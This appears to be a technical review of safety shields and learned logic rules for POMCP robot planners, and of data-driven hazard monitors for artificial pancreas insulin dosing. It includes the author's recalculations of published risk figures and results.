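| 90 | 0.910 | 0.011 | 4 | 1 |
| 70 | 0.898 | 0.027 | 51 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.828 | 0.070 | 171 | 31 |

Worse planners lead to more lenient rules, because the solver fits each rule to what the planner did. Even so, the number of unexpected decisions rises with the number of crashes, which is some evidence that the audit finds real mistakes.

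### How the shield chooses the legal actions

Before each real decision, the shield goes through the robot's actions one by one. An action is legal if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The shield contains no rule for the action.
2. The current belief satisfies the action's rule.
3. The current belief breaks the rule, but is within a Hellinger distance of 0.10 of at least one of 1,000 random beliefs that satisfy it.

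If no action is legal, the robot takes a default safe action that the expert chose in advance. On Tiger, where every action has a rule, the default is to listen. The speed-control robot never needs a default because its shield has a rule only for full speed, so slow and medium are always legal.

The tolerance of 0.10 is deliberate. In their 2021 shield paper, Mazzi and colleagues argue that a short template omits factors that matter for planning, and that the planner will reach beliefs that never appeared in the trace. If the rule allows full speed below a 5% risk of collision, they want the shield to block a fast move at 40%, but they think one at 5.2% could be acceptable.

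The shield removes illegal actions before the planner starts its simulations, so all of the simulations go to legal actions. A shield applied only after the planner had chosen an action would waste the simulations spent on illegal actions and would also need a way to pick a replacement. Checking the rules takes very little computation because the belief stays the same until the next real observation. The speed-control robot needed about 10 seconds of computation with or without the shield.

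The shield restricts only the first action of each simulation. Within a simulation the planner treats one particle as the true state, so after the first action there is no belief to compare with the rule. The planner can therefore rate a legal action highly because of what it expects to do afterwards, even if the shield will forbid those later actions. *Rule-based Shield Synthesis for Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli) lists shielding later actions as future work. This limitation probably matters little for speed control, where driving fast now doesn't change what the robot can do in the next subsegment. It could matter more for a robot that has to plan its battery use many steps ahead.

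### A limit on collision risk

In the 2021 template, the expert's hard clause was x₁ ≥ 0.9. This asks the expert to think in terms of confidence, although what they care about is collisions. In an ordinary POMDP, a designer can discourage collisions only by attaching a large penalty to them, and it's hard to tell what level of risk the planner will accept for a given penalty. Mazzi and colleagues therefore replaced the clause in 2023 with a direct limit on risk:

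- risk(x₁, 1 − x₁ − x₂, x₂) < 0.05

The function is the risk formula above, with collision probabilities taken from the simulator. Mazzi and colleagues call a rule with such a limit "risk-aware". The limit is a hard clause, so the solver must satisfy it no matter how risky the planner's actions were in the trace.

The clause constrains the thresholds by testing a single belief, in which p₀ equals x₁ and p₂ equals x₂. Mazzi and colleagues describe this as the worst case, with p₀ as low and p₂ as high as possible, and report a risk of 3.3% for the fitted rule.

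They do not check any other beliefs. The arithmetic in the rest of this subsection applies their published formula to their published rules, but they did not do it themselves.

The formula gives 3.7% for the tested belief, since 0.910 × 0.028 + 0.079 × 0.11 + 0.011 × 0.25 = 0.0369. For the rule fitted at c = 50, it gives 5.2%, which is over the limit, but the article reports 4.6%. Halving the 0.11 to 0.055 reproduces three of the four risks in the article and comes within 0.1 percentage points of the fourth, so the software may have used a different number from the printed one.

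A more serious problem is that the tested belief isn't the worst case. It would be if the template joined its two conditions with "and", but the template uses "or", so the rule accepts any belief with p₂ ≤ 0.011, whatever p₀ is. For example, it allows full speed at the belief (0, 0.989, 0.011), where the robot is almost certain that the segment is lightly obstructed. The risk there is 0.989 × 0.11 + 0.011 × 0.25 = 0.112, or about 11%, more than twice the limit. The same rule marks decision 4 in the audit as unexpected, though its risk is lower, at 6.8%.

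The three probabilities add up to 1, so the formula simplifies to risk = 0.11 − 0.082·p₀ + 0.14·p₂, which makes it easy to check the two conditions separately:

- With p₀ ≥ 0.910, the worst belief is (0.910, 0, 0.090), with a risk of 4.8%. This condition respects the limit by itself.
- With p₂ ≤ 0.011, the risk is above 5% whenever p₀ is below about 0.75. Lowering x₂ doesn't help. Even at x₂ = 0 the condition admits a segment that is certainly lightly obstructed, with a risk of 11%.

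So no fitted value of x₂ can make the second condition safe, and more data wouldn't reveal the problem to the solver, because the hard clause never looks at these beliefs. (Even with 0.055 in place of 0.11, the risk at (0, 0.989, 0.011) would be 5.7%.)

The robot's observation model determines whether it can ever hold such a belief. Castellini, Marchesini and colleagues describe the first version of the speed-control task in *Explaining the influence of prior knowledge on POMCP policies*. In that version, the sensor reports obstacles with probability 0 in an easy segment, 0.5 in a medium one and 1 in a difficult one. One "no obstacles" reading rules out a difficult segment, and one "obstacles" reading rules out an easy one. A robot that gets both readings in the same segment has the belief (0, 1, 0) after two steps, and the fitted rule would let it drive at full speed.

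The sensor in the 2023 version always leaves some uncertainty, and the robot gets only four or five readings per segment, so it may rarely or never become that sure that a segment is lightly obstructed. The fit is consistent with this. Because the template is an "if and only if", every decision to hold back at p₂ ≤ 0.011 counts as a violation, and there were at most 33 of those in 3,500 decisions. Either such beliefs rarely came up with a low p₀, or the robot drove fast when they did. If they never come up, the poor sensor is protecting the robot, and a better one would make the same shield less safe.

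The tolerance also allows moves whose risk exceeds the limit. Decision 5 has a risk of 5.05%, and the shield would allow it because its distance is below 0.10. That excess is trivial and consistent with the 5.2% example. But the tolerance measures the distance between beliefs, not the difference in risk. A belief of about (0.81, 0, 0.19) is still within 0.10 of (0.910, 0, 0.090), and its risk is 6.9%.

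The expert could repair the template in two simple ways. One is to add a lower bound on p₀ to the second condition, so that it reads "p₂ ≤ x₂ and p₀ ≥ x₃", and require risk(x₃, 1 − x₃ − x₂, x₂) < 0.05. With x₂ at 0.011, x₃ would have to be above 0.75. The first condition would need a separate check, which any x₁ above 0.901 passes. The other repair is to calculate the risk of the robot's current belief and forbid full speed whenever that risk is 5% or more, with no tolerance. I think the second repair is better because it works for any fitted thresholds and any sensor.

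Either repair would still limit the collision risk only for each move, not for the whole trip. A robot that took a 5% risk in each of the 35 subsegments would have an 83% chance of at least one collision.

### Rules for rocks and batteries

Mazzi and colleagues also built shields for two other problems. Under their template for rock sampling, the robot collects a rock if and only if it is at a rock it hasn't collected and the probability that the rock is valuable is at least u. A hard clause requires u ≥ 0.8. They weakened the planner by giving it fewer simulations. With 32,768 or more, it never collected a rock whose probability of being valuable was below the fitted threshold, and with 2,048 it did so 237 times in 100 runs.

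The fitted u was 0.835 with 262,144 simulations, the most used, and 0.800 or 0.801 with 16,384 or fewer. In the faulty traces from the smaller runs, the solver pushed u down to the expert's bound, and the data contributed almost nothing. The bound looks low given the published rewards. If a valuable rock earns 10 and a worthless one incurs a penalty of 100, collecting has a positive expected reward only when the probability that the rock is valuable exceeds about 0.91. Even the highest fitted u is below that, so the simulator may have used a smaller penalty than the article gives.

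In the battery problem, a robot has to cross 35 segments with a battery that holds 10 units. Crossing a segment uses one unit with 80% probability, and charging stations are 3 to 6 segments apart. The robot receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 5 for each recharge, and a penalty of 100 for running out of energy away from a station. It knows its position but has only a noisy estimate of its battery level.

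A rule about the immediate danger of moving would be of little use here, because the robot usually runs out several steps after the decision that doomed it. The template is therefore about recharging. At a station, the robot should recharge if and only if its probability of reaching the next station is below u. For a station three segments away, that probability is

success = 0.04·b₁ + 0.36·b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + … + b₁₀

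where bᵢ is the probability that the battery holds i units. The coefficients follow from the rules of the problem. The robot may arrive at the station with an empty battery, since it can recharge there, so it only needs some charge left after the first two segments.

- With one unit, neither of the first two segments may use any energy. The probability is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
- With two units, the robot fails only if both of the first two segments use one. The probability of success is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.
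- With three or more units, the robot always gets there.

Unlike the speed-control clause, this formula uses the robot's current belief, which is what the repaired risk limit would do as well.

Mazzi and colleagues tried three values of c: 60, 20 and 5. The fitted u stayed between 0.9897 and 0.9899, although the number of runs in which the robot ran out of energy rose from 0 to 1 to 11 out of 100. At u = 0.9897, a robot that is sure it has at least two units of energy should recharge once the probability of having exactly two is above 1.6%.

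Mazzi and colleagues write that the shield forces the robot to recharge when moving on is too dangerous, but in the published procedure a rule for recharging can make only recharging illegal. Moving has no rule, so it is always legal, even with a nearly empty battery. As published, the shield would prevent unnecessary recharges but would not make the robot recharge when it needs to. Blocking dangerous moves would require a rule for moving, such as "leave a station only if success is at least u". The software may contain such a rule.

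### Returns with and without the shield

For each setting, Mazzi and colleagues recorded a trace from the unshielded planner, fitted a rule to it, and ran the same planner again with the resulting shield. On Tiger, the shield restored the optimal return of 3.70 at every faulty setting, from as low as −4.17, and all of these gains were statistically significant. The other results are average discounted returns over 100 runs:

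| Problem | Setting | Without shield | With shield | Actions blocked | Significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed control | c = 103 (correct) | 24.72 ± 3.50 | 26.05 ± 3.64 | 7 | yes |
| Speed control | c = 90 | 18.03 ± 3.79 | 22.68 ± 3.52 | 12 | yes |
| Speed control | c = 70 | 4.94 ± 5.26 | 8.97 ± 4.56 | 51 | yes |
| Speed control | c = 50 | 0.69 ± 5.05 | 1.64 ± 4.53 | 171 | no |
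| Rock sampling | 16,384 simulations | 13.01 ± 0.57 | 13.14 ± 0.56 | 15 | no |
| Rock sampling | 8,192 simulations | 12.32 ± 0.58 | 12.39 ± 0.55 | 35 | no |
| Rock sampling | 4,096 simulations | 10.21 ± 0.77 | 11.98 ± 0.54 | 135 | yes |
| Rock sampling | 2,048 simulations | 8.83 ± 0.80 | 10.25 ± 0.58 | 237 | yes |
| Battery | c = 60 (correct) | 46.79 ± 0.32 | 48.82 ± 0.26 | 6 | not reported |
| Battery | c = 20 | 34.49 ± 1.36 | 43.04 ± 0.59 | 22 | not reported |
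| Battery | c = 5 | 30.29 ± 1.88 | 42.52 ± 0.36 | 155 | not reported |

The return went up in every row. The largest relative gain, 136% for speed control at c = 50, is the least meaningful because it isn't significant and amounts to 0.95 points on a starting value close to zero. The 5% gain at c = 103 is larger in absolute terms, at 1.33 points.

Mazzi and colleagues call the ± values standard deviations, but they are probably standard errors of the average. At c = 50, nearly a third of the unshielded runs in the audit included a crash with a 100-point penalty, so the standard deviation across runs must be well above 5. If so, the gains in the battery problem are several times larger than their uncertainty. The speed-control gains are much smaller relative to their uncertainty, and their significance depends on the paired test, which compares each shielded run with its unshielded counterpart.

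The speed-control results also don't show what effect the risk limit has, because they are identical to those in the 2021 paper by Mazzi and colleagues, whose template had no such limit.

These results also don't show directly that the shield prevents collisions, because neither paper reports crash counts with the shield on. The crash counts from the audit don't fit the gains very well. One crash takes at most 100 points off a run's score, or 1 point off the average over 100 runs. The audit found one crash at c = 90 and none at c = 103, yet the shield raised the average score by 4.65 and 1.33 points, respectively. Blocking a fast move can't earn the robot extra speed reward, so either the two experiments used different runs or the gains are partly chance.

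The published rewards raise a further doubt. On a segment that is certainly clear, driving fast has an expected collision penalty of 0.028 × 100 = 2.8. On the longest subsegment, which is 1.4 metres, driving fast also earns 2.8 more than driving slowly. Driving fast therefore matches driving slowly at best, and earns less everywhere else. If these figures are right, replacing a fast move with a slow one never lowers the expected return, so a shield would look good whatever its threshold. The correctly configured planner does drive fast above p₀ = 0.911, which suggests that the simulator differs from the description. A comparison with a shield that forbids full speed altogether would show whether the threshold matters, but Mazzi and colleagues don't report one. The battery problem lacks a similar comparison with a robot that recharges at every station. That robot would never fail, because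 a full battery always lasts until the next station, and the comparison would show how much return it would lose.

The rock sampling results best show the shield's practical value. With a shield, the planner scored 10.25 using 2,048 simulations and 2.4 seconds. Without one, it needed 4,096 simulations and 4.1 seconds to score 10.21. An expert's rule can therefore replace some of the computation, which is useful on a robot with a small processor.

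All of these tests were in simulators. Castellini, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning with state variable constraints*, ran a related speed-control planner on real robots, but without a shield.

### Why rules from faulty traces still helped

The shields for the faulty planners came from those planners' own traces, mistakes included. One reason they can still improve the planners is that, as on Tiger, occasional mistakes have little influence on the thresholds as long as the planner is usually right. The battery rule shows this most clearly, since u hardly changed while the planner got much worse. The shield then makes the planner do consistently what it already does most of the time.

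The other reason is the expert's hard clause, which takes over when mistakes are common, as it did in rock sampling, where u settled at 0.8. In speed control, the 2023 hard clause was weaker than the old one. It allowed x₁ to fall to 0.828 at c = 50, which the requirement x₁ ≥ 0.9 would have ruled out. At that threshold, even the condition on p₀ is unsafe, with a risk of up to 6.6%.

Like the Tiger experiments, the robot experiments include no comparison with a plain rule such as "drive fast only if p₀ is at least 0.9", so they can't show how much the fitted threshold and the expert's bound each contribute.

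### Errors in the actions without a rule

On Tiger, the shield has a rule for every action, and the shielded planner matches the optimal policy exactly. In speed control, the shield has a rule only for full speed. At c = 50, it blocked 171 fast moves, but the return was still only 1.64, compared with 26.05 for the shielded planner at the correct setting. Mazzi and colleagues explain that the misconfigured planner also makes many mistakes at low and medium speed, such as moving slowly on a clear path. The shield can't correct these because it treats both speeds as legal at any belief.

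Medium speed can also cause collisions, so some of the remaining mistakes may be dangerous as well as slow. A planner barred from driving fast through a heavily obstructed segment can still choose medium speed there. To prevent this, the expert would need a second template with its own risk limit, based on the collision probabilities at medium speed. Rules against driving too slowly would be harder to write, because slow is the only speed that never causes a collision, so a shield that forbade it would force the robot to take some risk.

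## Learning the rules from traces instead of writing them

The speed-control shield lacked a rule for every action, and writing a full set takes more knowledge of good behaviour than an expert may have. Meli, Mazzi and colleagues note in *From POMDP executions to policy specifications* that even domain experts may find it hard to define effective rules. Their group at the University of Verona, which also developed XPOMCP, therefore had a program work out the whole rule, both its structure and its numbers, from the planner's traces.

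### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that produces logical rules. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, describe what such a program needs:

- background knowledge, which is a set of facts and rules that the program takes for granted;
- positive examples, which the learned rules should imply, and negative examples, which they should not;
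- a language bias, which limits the form of the rules, for instance by fixing which terms may appear and how many.

The vocabulary and the language bias define the hypothesis space, the set of all rule sets the program could return. Without limits, this space is infinite.

In the introductory example, the program has to learn who is happy. Alice is a Lego builder who enjoys Lego, and she is happy. Bob is a Lego builder who doesn't enjoy Lego, Claire is an estate agent who does, and Dave is an estate agent who doesn't. None of these three is happy. The program returns the rule that a person is happy if they are a Lego builder and enjoy Lego. The first condition alone would wrongly include Bob, and the second alone would wrongly include Claire.

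Four examples are enough here because the data contain no mistakes. Planner traces have errors, so the Verona group uses ILASP, a learner that tolerates exceptions. It searches for a short rule set that explains as many examples as possible, and it reports how many are left unexplained.

### How a trace becomes a rule

Meli, Castellini and Farinelli (2024), in *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs*, illustrate the method with rock sampling on a 2 × 2 grid. In their version, sampling a valuable rock earns 10, sampling a worthless one costs 10, and leaving the grid on the east side earns 10. The trace has three steps:

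| Step | Rock 1 | Rock 2 | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% likely valuable, 1 cell away | 50%, 2 cells away | check rock 1 |
| 2 | 80%, 1 cell away | 50%, 2 cells away | move north |
| 3 | 80%, 0 cells away | 50%, 1 cell away | sample rock 1 |

The learner treats each action as a separate problem. For sampling, step 3 becomes an example in which the rules should imply "sample rock 1" but not "sample rock 2". In steps 1 and 2, they should not imply any sampling.

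The rule "sample a rock that is at least 80% likely to be valuable" explains step 3 but fails at step 2, where it would sample rock 1 from the next cell. "Sample a rock at distance 0" explains all three steps. Adding the 80% condition to this rule still explains all three but makes it longer, so ILASP returns the rule about distance alone.

That rule is reckless because it makes the robot sample any rock it stands on. In this trace, the robot never stood on a rock it was uncertain about, so nothing in the data shows that the probability matters. A run in which the robot reached an uncertain rock and checked it again would rule out the shorter rule.

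In the real experiment, Meli and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs of POMCP on a 12 × 12 grid with four rocks and kept the 492 with above-average returns, which gave 8,487 examples. From these, ILASP learned that the robot should sample its target rock when it is on the rock, hasn't sampled it yet, and assigns at least 90% probability to the rock being valuable. Sampling earns 10 if the rock is valuable and loses 10 if it isn't, so the expected reward is positive at any probability above 50%. The planner keeps checking past that point because another check takes only time.

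Under the other rules, the robot should move towards its target and check a rock it is standing on while the probability is 80% or less. It should leave once it has sampled a quarter of the rocks and some remaining rock is either probably worthless or 5 to 8 cells away. The upper limit of 8 makes no sense as advice, since a rock 9 cells away is an even better reason to leave. The learner was only required to describe what the planner did, without giving reasons.

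### What the human still supplies

ILASP can't invent terms, so Meli and colleagues had to provide the vocabulary. It includes the probability that a rock is valuable, its distance and direction, whether the robot has sampled it, and the share of rocks sampled so far. Most of the terms come straight from the definition of the problem, but the researchers added "target", meaning the rock the robot plans to sample next, and labelled the traces with it.

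Each rule could have at most eight parts and could refer only to the current situation, which left about 29,500 candidates. ILASP searched them in about six minutes. It could not learn rules that depend on the past, such as "check a rock at most five times".

The third choice is how finely to divide the numbers. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning Logic Specifications for Soft Policy Guidance in POMCP*, Mazzi, Meli and colleagues (2023) rounded probabilities down to multiples of ten percentage points because a finer scale could slow the solver in large problems. On that scale, "80% or less" covers everything below 90%, so the rules for checking and sampling leave no gap between them. But the learner could not return a threshold like the 0.835 that the template method found for rock sampling.

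### Suggestions in place of a shield

Learned rules steer the planner without forbidding anything. They enter POMCP in two places:

1. In the search tree, the planner starts as if it had already simulated each suggested action ten times with good results.
2. In the random play beyond the tree, it picks suggested actions somewhat more often. The weight of a suggested action is its rule's coverage, the share of examples the rule explains. Every other action gets the lowest coverage of any rule.

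On the 2 × 2 grid, the rule for moving north has 100% coverage, and the lowest coverage of any rule is 66%. If the rules suggest north, its probability is 1 / (1 + 6 × 0.66), or about 20%, and each of the other six actions has about 13%. (The article prints 16% and 12%, which don't add up to 100%.) Without any suggestion, each action would have 14%. In the full problem, coverage ranges from 57% to 85%, so a suggested action is at most 1.5 times as likely as an unsuggested one. The article describes these figures in one place as the percentage of examples covered and in another as the percentage not covered, but only the first description makes sense for a weight.

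No action's probability falls to zero, so POMCP still converges to the best policy if it has enough simulations. But this also means the rules can't guarantee that the planner will follow them, and it may still sample a rock that is probably worthless.

The suggestions also apply deeper in each simulation, where the shield for POMCP has no effect. During a simulation, the planner updates the robot's position but not the rocks' probabilities, so a simulated check can't raise a rock's probability from 50% to 90% and trigger the sampling rule.

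Meli and colleagues tested the effect of bad rules by learning a new set from a planner that ran 1,024 simulations per step instead of 32,768. In the new rules, the threshold for sampling fell from 90% to 70%, and the robot chose its target by distance alone. When these rules served as soft guidance, POMCP performed nearly as well as it did without rules. Its performance dropped sharply when they set the probability of actions the rules didn't recommend to zero in the random rollouts.

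A second planner, DESPOT, was more sensitive to bad rules. It keeps a lower and an upper estimate of how much reward it can still earn, and calculates the lower one by following a simple default policy. The learned rules served as this default policy, which never chose actions the rules did not suggest. Bad rules did little harm when the upper estimate was accurate, but a lot when it was crude.

### Against handwritten rules and a neural network

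The handwritten rules in the comparison come mainly from Silver and Veness, who published them along with POMCP. On the training grid, POMCP with learned rules needed only 1,024 simulations to match plain POMCP with 32,768, which cut the time per step from about 1 second to 0.1. The handwritten rules did slightly better. The hardest test had 20 rocks on a 20 × 20 grid:

| Planner | Return without rules | Return with learned rules | Return with handwritten rules | Seconds per step, learned | Seconds per step, handwritten |
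| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POMCP | 9.83 ± 0.75 | 13.99 ± 0.81 | 16.32 ± 0.71 | 15.8 | 34.3 |
| DESPOT | not reported | 10.18 ± 0.89 | 12.81 ± 0.57 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

In this test, the learned rules improve POMCP's performance about 64% as much as the handwritten ones do, so the abstract is generous in calling their performance "similar". Still, ILASP learned them on a much smaller grid with four rocks, and they transferred without changes. They also took about half as long per step as the handwritten rules here, although they were slower on the training grid.

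The second test problem, Pocman, is a version of Pac-Man in which the player detects ghosts and food only within two cells. The player gains 1 point for eating a pellet and 1,000 for clearing the level, and loses 100 for meeting a ghost or hitting a wall. From 43,055 examples, ILASP learned a single rule, which doesn't involve food: move in any direction that has no wall and at most a 50% probability of a ghost within six cells. In POMCP, neither this rule nor the handwritten one made a noticeable difference. In DESPOT, the two performed about equally well on the maps with ordinary settings, and both did far better than a default of always moving north.

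The comparison used a recurrent neural network that Subramanian and colleagues had designed for problems with hidden states. The network trained on 20,000 runs of rock sampling, while the rules were learned from 1,000. It mostly earned less on larger grids, but with four rocks on grids of 18 × 18 and above, it did better than POMCP. The network also has to be retrained whenever the number of rocks changes.

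This comparison favours the rules because they guide a planner that simulates thousands of futures before each move. The network has no model of the problem to simulate with, as Meli and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer comparison would use a network that suggests actions to the same planner.

The reported saving in time is also uncertain. Meli and colleagues report that training the network took about 1.5 hours and learning the rules took 0.3 hours, including 12 minutes to generate the traces. But they also report that the planner that generated the traces took about one second per step. At that speed, 1,000 runs of 17 steps would take nearly five hours, unless many ran in parallel.

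### How much data the rules need

To find out how many runs were necessary, Meli and colleagues learned the rock-sampling rules again from random subsets of the 1,000. They measured how much each result differed from the full rule set:

| Runs | Average difference from the full rules |
| --- | --- |
| 200 | 41% |
| 400 | 34% |
| 600 | 17% |
| 800 | 0% |

The rules from 600 runs look closer to the final ones than those from 400, but they performed worse. They told the robot to target any unsampled rock with an 80% or lower probability of being valuable, which includes rocks that are almost certainly worthless. The difference score doesn't show this mistake, but anyone who reads the rule can see it, which is a real advantage over a neural network.

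Agreement at 800 runs is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because that subset shares most of its runs with the full set. An independent batch of 1,000 runs would be a better test. In Pocman, ILASP found the same rule even with fewer or poorer traces.

### Actions that persist over time

Veronese, Meli and Farinelli (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time*, extended the method to actions that a robot repeats for several steps. The learner takes stretches of a trace in which the action stays the same and finds one rule for starting the action and another for continuing it. A program combines these rules with the known effects of each action to work out a sequence, such as "east, east". The planner receives the sequence as a suggestion, and the program uses the rules again only when the longest current sequence runs out.

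The learner still used 1,000 runs, but its vocabulary no longer included "target". The new rules for movement in rock sampling explain 83% to 99% of their examples, compared with 57% to 73% for the old ones. The rules for checking and sampling come from the 2024 work, with "target" removed. Returns were similar to those with the 2024 rules, and POMCP needed less time per step.

These are DESPOT's average returns on Pocman when it uses its more accurate upper estimate. In the harder settings, food is scarcer and nearby ghosts always chase Pocman.

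| Map | Handwritten | 2024 rules, as reported in 2024 | 2024 rules, as reported in 2025 | Persistent actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, ordinary | 52.37 | 55.64 | 55.64 | 59.02 |
| Large, ordinary | 72.56 | 70.00 | 67.08 | 71.51 |
| Small, harder | 12.98 | 17.56 | 6.71 | 21.21 |
| Large, harder | 16.30 | 10.63 | 10.63 | 12.87 |

The persistent actions beat the 2024 rules on every map, but the size of the gain on the small, harder map depends on which article's figure for the old rules is right. The gain is very large against 6.71 but within the uncertainty against 17.56 ± 3.53. Veronese and colleagues don't explain why the figure changed, although the setting appears to be the same and the handwritten result is identical. With the crude upper estimate, the persistent actions did slightly worse than the 2024 rules on both harder maps. They also saved no time in Pocman, where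 DESPOT took about 1.1 seconds per step with either set.

### Templates, data and hard limits

Mazzi and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect users to write accurate rules for complex problems. Learning the rules removes the need for a template but seems to require more data. The template method fitted its speed-control thresholds to 100 runs, and its active variant needed only 10, while the learned rock-sampling rules took about 800 runs to settle. This comparison is rough because the problems differ and none of these papers applies both methods to the same traces.

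A bigger difference concerns hard limits on risk. A trace shows which action the planner chose, but not whether the other actions were dangerous or just slightly worse. Meli and colleagues explain in a footnote that a learner can acquire a hard constraint from examples of forbidden behaviour, but that domain experts usually have to provide those examples. They did not include any.

The learned numbers are therefore unsuitable as safety limits. A 50% chance of a nearby ghost may be a useful cut-off for deciding which moves to simulate first, but it would be alarming as a limit on risk. The corresponding figure in the 2025 rules is 80%. When the traces came from a weak planner, the sampling threshold dropped to 70%, whereas the hard clause in the rock-sampling template kept the same kind of drop from going below 80%.

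An expert could add a hard limit to the background knowledge, since ILASP's rule language, answer set programming, allows constraints. But the expert would then be writing a rule and choosing a number again, at least for the dangerous actions. It may be sensible to use learned rules to make the planner efficient and a few written ones to keep it safe, but the Verona papers don't test this combination.

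### Task rules from demonstrations

The 2025 extension did not change the amount of data or the lack of hard limits. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (Borys and Stepanova, May 2026), a workshop paper, makes some progress on both in a much easier setting. A simulated robot builds towers from blocks on a 3 × 3 grid, and a learner called Popper infers the rules from correct and incorrect constructions.

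They split the task into three concepts and taught them in order, so that later rules could use earlier ones:

| Concept | Examples needed | Examples needed when hand-picked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which material belongs at each height | 40 | 13 |
| What counts as a tower | 166 | 50 |
| Where towers may stand | 37 | 14 |
| Total | 243 | 77 |

With these numbers of examples, the system recovered the correct rules and solved every test task. The training towers were two or three blocks high, and the tests included towers of four at new locations. The researchers contributed to this generalisation by specifying that wood belongs on the fourth level. The definition of a tower generalised without help because the learned rule is recursive, defining a tower as a correct block with a correct tower on top of it.

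The 243 examples are about 1/35 of the number in rock sampling, but the block world has no hidden states, sensor noise or planning errors, and no probability thresholds to estimate. Each example is a single labelled fact, and one demonstration can supply several.

The learned rules act as hard constraints, so the planner discards any sequence of moves that breaks them. They can do this because the training data include forbidden constructions, which the researchers generated from the correct rules. In practice, a person who knows what is forbidden would have to supply these examples. Borys and Stepanova also list the vocabulary, the order of the concepts and the limits on rule form as manual work. Nothing in their system expresses a limit such as "at most a 5% risk of collision".

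## Safety monitors for an artificial pancreas

A simulator makes it easier to collect examples of forbidden behaviour, because an engineer can break a controller on purpose, run it on a simulated patient and see which runs end in harm. A group at the University of Virginia did this for the artificial pancreas, a system that doses insulin automatically for people with type 1 diabetes. The researchers wrote the rule templates by analysing hazards and used simulated accidents to set the numerical limits in them. These limits describe when an action has led to harm, rather than what a planner usually does, as the Verona group's fitted limits do.

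### Sensor, controller and pump

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas has a sensor that estimates glucose, a controller (often a phone app) that calculates an insulin dose every five minutes, and a pump that delivers it. Each dose affects the glucose level that the sensor estimates next.

Glucose should stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Too much insulin pushes it below that range (hypoglycaemia), which can cause seizures, loss of consciousness and death. Too little lets it rise above the range (hyperglycaemia), which damages tissue over time.

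Insulin works slowly, so the controller also has to track "insulin on board", the insulin that the pump has delivered but the body has not yet used. A dose that is right for a patient with no insulin on board can be dangerous for one with several units on board.

The Virginia monitor sits between the controller and the pump. It reads the glucose values and the commands and needs no access to the controller's code.

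### From accidents to rule templates

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, derive their templates from a hazard analysis that works backwards from accidents:

1. List the accidents and the hazards that lead to them. Here the hazards are too much insulin and too little.
2. Choose the quantities that describe the situation. They use glucose, insulin on board, and the rate of change of each.
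3. Combine every situation with each of four actions: decrease, increase, stop or keep the insulin rate.
4. Mark the combinations that could lead to a hazard.

Clinicians contribute to the first step, and an analyst does the second by hand. A computer can do the third step, and also the fourth if it has a simulator. The exact limits can remain unspecified throughout.

The result is a set of 12 templates. Eleven have a free parameter for insulin on board, and one has a free parameter for glucose. The first template is

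G[t₀,tₑ] ( (BG > BGT ∧ BG′ > 0) ∧ (IOB′ < 0 ∧ IOB < β₁) ⇒ ¬u₁ )

BG is blood glucose, BGT is its target value, IOB is insulin on board, a prime marks a rate of change, and u₁ is the action "decrease insulin". The rule forbids the controller from decreasing insulin at any moment of the run when glucose is above target and rising, and insulin on board is below β₁ and falling. The hazard analysis supplies every part of the rule except the threshold β₁.

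Other templates guard against low glucose. If glucose is below target and falling while insulin on board is above β₆ and rising, the controller must not increase insulin. The simplest template, the one with the glucose parameter, requires the controller to stop insulin whenever glucose is below a limit.

Fitting can't make up for a missing template. Almost all of the 12 templates apply only when glucose is rising or falling. If a patient's glucose stays at 300 mg/dL, the only high-glucose rule that applies is the one against stopping insulin, so the controller could decrease the dose without breaking any rule. This gap is less serious than it looks because sensor readings are rarely flat for long.

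### Fitting β₁ to one patient

Patients differ too much for one set of limits to suit everyone. In one simulator, the same faults led to a hazard in 6.7% of runs for one patient and 92.4% for another. Zhou and colleagues therefore fit the limits separately for each patient, using runs with a faulty controller.

They label the runs automatically with a standard risk index, which turns each glucose reading into a score:

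risk = 10 · (1.509 · [(ln BG)^1.084 − 5.381])²

The risk score is zero at a glucose level of about 112.5 mg/dL and about 7.7 at both 70 and 180 mg/dL. An hour of readings counts as hazardous if the average risk is still rising and exceeds 5 for low glucose or 9 for high glucose.

For the first template, the relevant runs are those in which the controller decreased insulin in the situation described and the patient ended up with too little. Each such run has a margin r = β₁ − IOB, and the rule catches the run if r is positive and misses it if r is negative. A very large β₁ would catch every such run, but the monitor would also flag reasonable reductions made when plenty of insulin is already active, so the best β₁ leaves a small positive margin.

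The fitting program looks for the β₁ with the lowest average loss over the hazardous runs, where

loss(r) = e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r))

The first term grows very quickly as r becomes more negative, which penalizes missed hazards heavily. The second grows steadily as r becomes more positive, which discourages loose limits. The sum of these two terms is smallest at r = 0, and the third term moves the minimum to about r = 0.5, on the safe side. The loss is 5.4 at r = −2 but only 1.2 at r = 2.

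Suppose a patient has three hazardous runs, with 1.2, 1.4 and 1.9 units of insulin on board when the controller cut the dose (invented numbers):

| β₁ | Margins | Average loss | Runs caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.3, 0.1, −0.4 | 0.54 | 2 of 3 |
| 2.0 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.42 | 3 of 3 |
| 3.0 | 1.8, 1.6, 1.1 | 0.79 | 3 of 3 |

The loss is lowest at about 2.0, just above the largest of the three values. Ordinary squared error would be lowest at their average, 1.5, which would miss the third run.

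The optimisation problem also requires every hazardous run to have a non-negative margin. A single mislabelled run with 5 units on board would therefore raise β₁ to 5, whereas a MAX-SMT solver could leave that run out. Runs without a hazard don't appear in the formula, so the fit limits false alarms only by keeping β₁ tight.

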